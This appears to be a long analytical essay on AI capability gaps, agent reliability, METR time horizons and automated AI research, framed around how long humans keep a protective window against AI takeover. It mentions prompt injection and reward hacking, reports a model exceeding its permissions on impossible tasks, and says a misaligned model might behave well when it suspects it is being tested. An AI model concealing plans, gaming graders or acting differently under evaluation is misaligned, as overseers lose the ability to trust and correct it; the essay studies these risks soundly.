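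Adversaries are another source of unevenness. A scientist can use AI for research without anyone trying to trick it, but a military system has enemies with good reason to try. Toner mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. The clearest experiments are still on Go, where new attackers kept beating the repaired programs. KataGo's developers have not claimed that its 2026 networks are immune. This matters a good deal for takeover, because people who noticed an attempt would be adversaries too.

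Toner's last reason is physical work. Robots can already mix powders and measure the results in some materials laboratories, but Toner's husband, a chemist, often has to build a part, work out why it doesn't fit and build another. Even mostly digital jobs can have a physical side, such as walking through a venue to plan an event. The nearest evidence from 2026 is about vision. Models did far worse than people on ActiveVision in July, and newer ones are much better at other visual questions, but neither result is strong evidence about whether they could fix laboratory equipment.

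### Training on messier work

Developers can turn some of these problems into training tasks. A simulated agent environment is a software copy of a workplace, perhaps with an invented company's e-mail, customer records and payment system. The agent might handle a complaint, and a program then checks whether the right customer got the right refund. The designer can also add outdated instructions or a customer who lies, so the agent practices dealing with missing context and adversaries.

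When work has no single correct result, developers can use a graded rubric. For a business plan, an expert might award four points for realistic costs, three for naming the main competitor and three for explaining what could go wrong. A second model then grades each plan against the rubric. A plan with realistic costs and the right competitor, but nothing about the risks, would get 7 out of 10. Partial credit also makes learning easier. If the model being trained writes eight poor plans, they will rarely all get the same score, so training can reinforce the better ones.

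A rubric only approximates what people want. A foolish plan could satisfy every item, and training would then favour it. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the designer intended. A better grader reduces the problem, but the grader then needs some of the judgment that training was supposed to teach.

OpenAI is moving in this direction. In the interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois discusses extending reinforcement learning to real-world work and shifting from verifiable rewards towards rewarding what users find useful, which is messier to judge.

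Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, doubts that this will scale. Kruer thinks models generalize well only to tasks very close to those they trained on, and that even small changes can cause failure or reward hacking. If so, developers would need exact specifications for a huge number of tasks, and few experts know how to write them. Kruer estimates that chip design has about three engineers writing specifications and checking work for every engineer who designs. Famous mathematical conjectures are easier because their statements are already exact specifications.

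The cost of building training tasks is a good reason to expect slow progress in small or unprofitable fields, though it could fall if AI systems learn to build the tasks themselves. The claim about generalization seems too strong after ARC-AGI-3.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that pretraining creates intelligence and most other techniques only harness it. OpenAI's figures, as relayed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The geometric average probability of the correct next token, e^(−loss), therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

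Most of this improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

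It is unclear whether the new rate will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had been failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of research at once and use a large stock of computing power. If so, much of the sudden fall in loss is catching up, and the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

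The broad capability indexes did not show the same break. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, two models with the same loss could gain very different amounts from a long chain of reasoning.

### Why a lower loss can leave weak spots

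Pretraining loss is an average, so common material dominates it. Suppose 90% of a test set is routine text with a loss of 0.7, and the other 10% is unusual material with a loss of 2.0. The average is 0.83. If the loss on the routine text falls to 0.6 and the rest stays the same, the average drops to 0.74. That is a bigger fall than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the model got no better at the unusual material. A skill needed for one token in 10,000 would barely affect the average.

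OpenAI also measured the loss only on its own code. This may not matter much, because Ivanov found that using web text instead hardly changed the main result. But the loss on either kind of text doesn't measure whether a model can follow a rope through a photograph.

The loss also describes the model before reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which presents Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that the measure misses what reinforcement learning teaches, including how to solve science problems and write code. Two models could therefore have the same loss but quite different strengths.

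A given loss also doesn't correspond to a known list of abilities. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Falling loss is good evidence that models are improving in general, but we can't use it to predict when a particular gap will close.

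### A rising fallback level

A middle view in this debate is that pretraining and reinforcement learning shape different parts of the profile. Pretraining sets a fallback level, which is how well a model does on tasks nobody trained it for. Reinforcement learning raises performance far above that level on the subjects it covers, but performance drops back towards the fallback level when a task falls too far outside those subjects.

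On this view, the last weak spots would disappear once the fallback level passed human ability in every area, even if the strongest abilities were still far above it. Until then, developers could improve weak areas one at a time by extending reinforcement learning to more subjects. Full automation could still be 10 or 20 years away if this training works poorly on many important tasks and the fallback level rises slowly.

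Critics think reinforcement learning is less narrow than this view suggests. To solve hard problems, a model has to learn to divide up a task, check its work and recognize which methods it can rely on. These habits are useful almost everywhere, so reinforcement learning might raise the fallback level too. The benefit would be greatest on long tasks. If the steps are independent and each must succeed, improving the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of finishing five steps from 77% to 95%, and of finishing fifty steps from 8% to 61%.

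The evidence is mixed on how much these habits transfer. Results on WeirdML V2 suggest that some gains are limited to tasks similar to those used in training, while results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models can handle unfamiliar games. Claude Fable 5.2 improved most on the visual questions where Fable 5.1 was weakest. We would expect this if the fallback level were rising, but it could also have happened because Anthropic trained the model specifically on images.

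Of the abilities a takeover would require, hacking and much of AI research are the easiest to train with automatic checks, so they are likely to be among AI's strongest abilities. Persuasion, concealment and planning over months are harder to check and will probably stay closer to the fallback level. If so, how long the protective window lasts depends largely on how fast that level rises and whether developers find good ways to train those three abilities directly.

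## Does commercial pressure fix unreliable agents?

Developers choose what to train partly by what customers will pay for, and many customers want agents they don't have to watch. In an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, unreliability was the most common concern about AI, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents have become much better at long tasks as companies have competed to sell them. But giving a weak agent a human helper is often cheaper than fixing the weakness, so some weaknesses could remain for a long time in products that sell well.

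### What checking costs

One bad step can spoil a long task. If an agent books the flights and hotel for a conference but reserves the hall for the wrong week, the flight and hotel bookings are useless. A customer who doesn't know which step will fail has to check all of them.

Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and checking an agent's version takes one. If the check finds a mistake, the person starts again from scratch. The average human time is then:

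human time = checking time + chance of failure × time to do the task

An agent that succeeds half the time still leaves the person with three of the original four hours of work, on average. At 90% success the person spends 1.4 hours, and at 99% just over one hour. Nearly all of that last hour is checking, so the only large saving left would come from no longer checking the agent's work.

Whether a customer should check an agent's work depends on how long an unnoticed failure takes to fix. If it takes 40 hours, checking is worthwhile until the agent succeeds about 97% of the time. If it takes five hours, checking was never worthwhile.

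Moderately reliable agents can still sell well where their work is easy to check. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code before using it. A customer-service agent that issues refunds by itself has no reviewer, and a 10% failure rate could make it unusable.

### Anthropic's shop

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes the shop as a mini-fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

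The second phase went much better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, neither of which was specially trained in shopkeeping. It also had customer records, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

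Making Claudius follow procedures was one of the most useful changes. It used to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new instructions required it to research both first, so its prices and delivery times increased but became realistic.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, but this was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

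Claudius still did badly with unusual requests. An engineer offered it a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for less than the minimum wage. Employees also convinced it that they had elected a colleague called Mihir as the real chief executive.

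We can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, and the employees had grown tired of asking for discounts. The models are more than a year old, and Anthropic has since run a marketplace experiment. Still, the shop is a good example of how a business handles an unreliable agent. Software and procedures handled the routine mistakes, and people stocked the shelves, approved the purchases and dealt with whatever else went wrong.

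### How far does 99% reliability trail 50%?

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours, and that it usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person.

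METR reports horizons for 50% and 80% success, but not for 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. We have to assume something about how agents fail to estimate it.

The simplest assumption comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general:

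success rate = 0.5^(t / H)

Here t is the length of the task and H is the 50% horizon. The longest task that the agent can do with success rate p is:

t = H × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 99% success, this gives a horizon about 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon. Growing by a factor of 69 takes about 6.1 doublings, so an agent that succeeds at a task half the time now should succeed 99% of the time about six doublings later.

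In METR's latest fit, horizons double every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months. The table uses both doubling times and a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task for the example agent | Delay at 129 days per doubling | Delay at seven months per doubling |
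|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 5 hours 9 minutes | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 2 hours 26 minutes | 12 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 14 minutes | 26 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 83 seconds | 40 months | 66 months |

Under this model, agents do become highly reliable, but late. GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, would fail 14% of half-hour tasks, while an agent with a 16-hour horizon would fail 2%.

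### Where the constant-failure assumption breaks

METR's measurements don't quite fit this model, because agents fail short tasks more often than they would if the risk were constant. Under constant risk, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but the measured ratios are higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 4. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), which makes its ratio 5.5. Metavert gives more recent figures of at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%, again a ratio of 4 or more.

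Ord gave up the assumption in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data found that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. The revised model, in Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has an extra parameter, k:

success rate = 0.5^((t / H)^k)

When k = 1, the risk of failure is constant. k is estimated at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, so it would trail by about ten doublings, or 3.6 years at the current pace.

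The same change makes agents look better on very long tasks. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed about 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% under constant risk. A person with the same 50% horizon would succeed about 20% of the time, possibly because people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes. Newer models had a lower risk of failure throughout a task, but k had hardly changed.

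We can't tell from the data which curve is right. The type of curve METR uses fits about as well as Ord's revised one, but it gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". I would treat two years as a rough figure, more likely too short than too long.

An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who knows which tasks the agent always completes can rely on it for those long before its average reaches 99%, but retrying won't help with the tasks it always fails.

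Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

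The longest horizons are also very hard to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its task set could not give reliable results above 16 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate.

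The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that this never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and a program that can score the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which estimates horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But in October, OpenAI's agents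 completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so their 50% horizon on real work is probably a few hours at most.

### Is reliability improving more slowly than average success?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model tried every task five times, across 165 general-assistant tasks, which involved things like browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service requests. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made the tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

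Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, with moderate gains on the airline requests and almost none on the general-assistant tasks. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* quotes figures from an early version of the study, in which accuracy on the general-assistant tasks rose by 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers later corrected an error in one of their consistency calculations, so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers.

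Some kinds of reliability did improve. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. Most models also handled tool failures well. But many still did worse when a task was reworded without changing its meaning, and on the general-assistant tasks, newer models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* also shows a large gap for every model between the tasks it can solve at least once and those it solves every time.

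The overall score may understate what customers have gained, because it deliberately separates reliability from success. If p is the share of tries that succeed, an agent's consistency on a task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that fails all five tries gets a perfect consistency score of 1. A newer version that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, although nearly every customer would prefer it. The score is also higher when an agent takes the same steps and uses the same resources on each run, which may matter to an auditor but not to a customer who only wants a refund.

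METR's results point to faster progress. In its original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. The two findings are compatible because agents are becoming more dependable on tasks of any given length, but customers also give them harder tasks, where they are erratic again. The Princeton study covers models only up to mid-2026. Later models are much more consistent on single questions, so agents may have improved too.

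### The reverse salient

In One Useful Thing, Mollick argues that companies concentrate on what Thomas Hughes called the reverse salient, the one problem that holds back a whole system. He gives mathematics as an example of an ability that improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier.

This makes commercial sense when a job needs several abilities at once. If an agent gets two stages of a three-stage job right 99% of the time and the third only 50% of the time, it finishes the job 49% of the time. Perfecting one of the strong stages would add half a percentage point, but raising the weak one to 60% would add nearly ten.

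AI companies rarely publish what they spend on training environments for agents, so most of the evidence of investment is indirect. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes large increases in reinforcement learning during 2025. The length of tasks that agents can complete doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days before that. Other things changed over the same period, but this is roughly what we would expect if the spending was helping agents complete longer tasks.

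Commercial pressure did not produce a sudden jump in agents' time horizons. Greenblatt had thought that a big enough increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, if its central estimate is right. Cotra, whose median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, decided by early March that this was much too conservative.

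A bottleneck attracts this kind of effort only if customers can't easily get around it. When GPT-4.1 reproduced medical reviews but couldn't email scientists to ask for missing data, the researchers could do that themselves. Some bottlenecks also have nothing to do with AI's ability. A drug trial has to recruit patients and wait for results, however quickly AI finds the drug. Mollick expects each advance to leave new gaps for people to fill.

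Developers put even less effort into fixing rare weaknesses. Fixing KataGo's trouble with rings would have made almost no difference to its record in ordinary games. A company with a similar fault in its office agent would probably spend its money fixing something customers complain about.

### Which repairs does the market buy?

Customers pay for agents that can finish long tasks, and AI companies also want them for their own research. Those agents need to recover from errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Customers also want agents that can use ordinary software, and OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as the best computer-use model in the world.

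An agent that can keep an office project going for weeks, notice when a step has failed and operate any program on a computer has much of what it would need to carry out a long plan of its own, including a takeover attempt. This can happen without any developer intending it, because the same training builds the skills for both.

Customers also pay for restraint, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can do a lot of damage. OpenAI tested whether models facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond what they had permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is good news if it carries over to real work, but a misaligned model with good judgment might also behave well if it suspected it was being tested.

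Judgment is harder to sell and harder to train. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included more open-ended work, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Customers would like better judgment, but until someone works out how to train it, they can have the agent do most of the work and leave the important choices to a person.

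Few legitimate customers want an agent that hides its plans from the people monitoring it. Agents could still get better at concealment as a side effect, because an agent that predicts people well or makes fewer careless mistakes is harder to catch. Demand for agents that are hard to trick is more mixed, since a bank has good reason to pay for one but a small shop can have someone approve unusual requests.

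How customers work around the remaining weaknesses matters for takeover risk. Software workarounds would help a hostile agent as much as a shopkeeper, since the agent could write its own checklists or keep its own record of prices. Human review works only while people cooperate, and they would stop approving purchases if they realized what the agent was doing. A weakness that businesses leave to human reviewers could therefore reappear as soon as an agent acted against people. But businesses also have a reason to get rid of the reviewers. In the four-hour example, checking accounts for about 96% of the remaining human work once the agent succeeds 99% of the time.

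## Could AI-automated research close the remaining gaps?

Some weaknesses persist because fixing them costs more than customers will pay. If AI systems did their own research, fixes could become much cheaper, and the systems could work on many weaknesses at once. The argument for this has three steps, each of which can fail.

1. AI research is unusually easy to check, so AI systems will master it before most other work. This fails if the parts of research that matter most are the ones nobody can check quickly.
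2. Once AI systems do the research, AI improves much faster. This fails if computing power limits progress, or if a few essential jobs still need people.
3. Developers, or the AI systems themselves, aim the faster progress at whatever is still weak. This fails if research skills don't carry over to other work and the missing data can come only from slow experience in the real world.

### Why AI might master AI research early

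Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, debated these steps with Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*). Greenblatt argued that companies can turn much of AI research into training tasks. For example, a model might get eight graphics chips and have to train a tiny language model, about the size of GPT-2 (2019), as fast as possible. In another, the developer hides a subtle bug in a training program and the model has to find it.

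In some ways AI research suits automatic training better than mathematics does. A researcher trying to double the speed of a training run can measure when they are halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell how close they are to a proof. The gains from separate improvements to a model also tend to add up.

Patel was less sure that a model could be trained to come up with ideas such as scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. Such training is hard because it took a long and expensive series of experiments to find out that scaling laws were very valuable. Greenblatt replied that the important ideas in machine learning are simple compared with those in mathematics, and that progress depends more on good intuition about the details of experiments. Greenblatt thinks AI systems already match mediocre human researchers,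 though a mediocre researcher isn't much help.

By November Patel had largely accepted the first step. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI's recent run of mathematical results is a preview of what will happen in AI development. Mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject, so settling conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies just want models that work better, so an AI that works through well-defined problems would be enormously useful to them even if it never had a deep idea.

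### How much faster would research go?

Greenblatt's median guess is that AI systems as good as the best human researchers would make as much progress in one year as is now made in four or five. Very roughly, five years of progress separates GPT-3 from Claude Mythos 5, one of the strongest models at the time of the debate.

A company couldn't build many years' worth of new data centers in that time, so most of the progress would have to come from better methods. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and Greenblatt estimates that Mythos took a little over 1,000 times as many. With today's methods and the same amount of computation as GPT-3, a company could train a model somewhat better than GPT-4. On this basis, Greenblatt estimates that five years of overall progress would require about eight years' worth of better methods. The example suggests a higher figure, perhaps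 ten, since about six years of better methods gave only about three years of overall progress without more computation.

AI already seems to be speeding up research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

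A doubling is compatible with very different futures. In July 2025 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automated AI research, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four ways that automation might go:

- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, which becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive. Bottlenecks appear but soon give way.
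- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research, but the discoveries are too small to keep the process going, and progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some parts of research, and the parts it can't do hold back the rest.
- **Expanding pie:** whenever AI takes over one kind of work, researchers find that further progress needs another kind that only people can do.

Amdahl's law comes from computer science. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by:

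speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, research goes about nine times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to ten. If AI can do only half the work, research can never go more than twice as fast. Anthropic's doubling could therefore be an early stage of an explosion, or AI may already do half the work so fast that speeding up that half further would add little.

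More data might not settle the matter, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. At the time of the workshop, models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software around the model. The second explanation later gained some support when changing two software settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. But if AI companies are automating the easy-to-check tasks first, even very fast progress on those is weak evidence about progress on harder-to-check tasks.

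### Can a data center prepare AI for the world outside?

In August, Patel doubted the third step most. A company can put a coding problem into a training environment and run it thousands of times, but it can't do that with running a profitable business or negotiating a trade deal. An AI doing research would also struggle to tell whether its new model was good at such things. People used GPT-4.5 when OpenAI released it and were disappointed, but an AI confined to a data center couldn't test a model's political skill that way.

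Patel added that models became good at coding partly because companies bought huge amounts of training material from human experts. Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data, and that knowing which training tasks to build mattered more than hiring more experts. Patel pointed out that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. That is a fair answer to the point about spending, since something essential can still take up a small share of the budget.

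Greenblatt gave three replies to the problem of long real-world tasks.

The first was that models could learn how to learn. Developers would train them in a wide range of unfamiliar situations, where they have limited resources and have to adapt to feedback. With enough of this practice, a model could start work at the chipmaker TSMC and learn on the job. Greenblatt's evidence comes from programming, where a model can understand a large code base in an hour about as well as a person could after a few weeks, although not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet could perhaps match what a person would understand after a day.

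The second reply was that researchers could test models on unfamiliar real-world tasks lasting a few days. Success on those would be some evidence that a model could handle longer ones. The third reply was that AI could transform the world through research and engineering alone, so the gap in political skill would matter less even if it remained.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 and the *Continual Learning Exam* support the first reply for small games, but much less for whole jobs. The second reply seems weaker because a test that lasts a few days can't show whether an agent would lose a client's trust after six months.

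The workshop participants disagreed about the same thing. Some found it obvious that an AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected companies to need expensive "last-mile" data for each new field. Toner and colleagues trace this disagreement to two questions:

- **Sample efficiency:** how much data does a model need to learn a new task? People often manage with very little.
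- **Serial experimentation:** how often does one trial have to finish before the next can start? If learning to manage a factory takes 20 trials of a month each, a faster thinker still needs 20 months, unless a simulation or many factories running in parallel can replace some of them.

AI research could directly improve sample efficiency. It could do less about the length of a trial.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, November 2026) gives a more general reason to expect narrow research skill to have broad benefits. Advances made for one task can also help with others. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple coding problems and are now useful for much else. Patel suggests measuring this kind of progress by, for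 example, how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen.

Cindy Wu objected that defining a measure that AI can't game is most of the work. Patel's measures answer this objection well when the goal is general learning ability, but they are less useful for testing whether a model can win over a hostile official. Pretraining loss, one of these measures, can fall a long way without any improvement in rare skills.

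Even without much transfer, automated research could close gaps one by one. An AI company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand new training environments, far more than one person could have built alone. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) predicts that AI will speed up every stage of this process, but that the resulting superintelligence will be jagged. Companies would cover the economy one workflow at a time, reaching some workflows late or not at all.

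### What could still be weak once research is automated?

Greenblatt distinguishes between automating AI research and matching people at everything. Matching people at everything is probably harder, because it means removing every deficit, including ones that hardly matter for research. An automated AI researcher would work mostly with code, text and numbers, so it could do the whole job while still misreading photographs. Greenblatt expects AI to replace Patel's video editors at around the time it automates AI research, but says when the editors are replaced depends heavily on how much effort companies put into getting AI to understand video.

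Ajeya Cotra divides automation into three milestones in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Each compares what would happen to a field's output if all the people disappeared with what would happen if all the AI systems did. The table adds what each milestone would mean for weak spots.

| Milestone in AI research | Definition | Weak spots that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, progress is slower but doesn't stop | Nearly any weakness that doesn't bring the work to a complete halt |
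| Parity | Losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people | Many research skills at which people are still better |
| Supremacy | Progress would speed up without people | Mainly skills that AI research doesn't need |

Large gaps can remain at parity because people and AI systems can be very useful to each other. Suppose a company makes 100 units of progress a year with both people and AI, 40 with only people, and 41 with only AI. It has reached parity, but removing the people would still cut its progress by 59%.

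Cotra thinks today's agents probably fall just short of adequacy. If they replaced all human researchers, they would probably get badly stuck within weeks. She expects adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She expects the last step to be quick because millions of AI researchers would by then be working on the remaining problems.

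The same milestones apply to AI production, which includes chip factories, power plants and mines. Supremacy in production would require skill with robots and a huge variety of physical work. Cotra thinks people would then have nothing to contribute to almost any physical goal whose success an outsider could measure. Very few of the weaknesses that might hinder a takeover would remain, but supremacy in production could come well after supremacy in research.

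Some forecasts of an "AI researcher" describe a system closer to parity with humans than to supremacy over them. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. A company at that point might still lose a lot if it fired its people.

### When might it happen?

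In November 2026, many forecasters moved their predictions to earlier dates, largely in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's earliest forecast, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

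Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly over whether better AI researchers could keep producing large improvements with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%, and expects current limitations, such as needing too much data to learn something, to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI runs the research.

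| Forecaster | AI automates AI research | AI is better than people at everything |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt (August) | around 2030–31 | median around 2033 |
| Patel (November) | matches the best researchers within a couple of years, possibly months | by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo (November) | slightly more likely than not in 2027 | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil (November) | no separate date | about 20% before 2029, with full automation around 2040 |

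The forecasters define their milestones differently, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

Greenblatt's two dates are about two years apart, but Greenblatt also says that once AI has fully automated AI research, it will probably be better than people at every job within a year. Both can be true if the gap is usually short but occasionally very long. Imagine five equally likely futures in which AI automates AI research in 2028, 2030, 2031, 2032 and 2035. In the 2028, 2030 and 2032 futures, AI surpasses people at everything one year later. In the other two, weak spots remain for ten years before it does. The median gap is then one year, but the median dates are 2031 and 2033, which are two years apart.

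Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). His forecast doesn't require every gap to close, since he thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data center could be capable enough that people would have little chance against it.

### Slow change in research, fast change elsewhere

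Daniel Paleka made a different prediction in 2025, in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*. AI companies all want to automate AI research, so they keep looking for easy improvements there, and progress should be fairly steady. Other work gets less attention. Paleka expected a year or two in which public models would do much worse than they could at tasks unrelated to AI research, because the best researchers were busy automating AI research.

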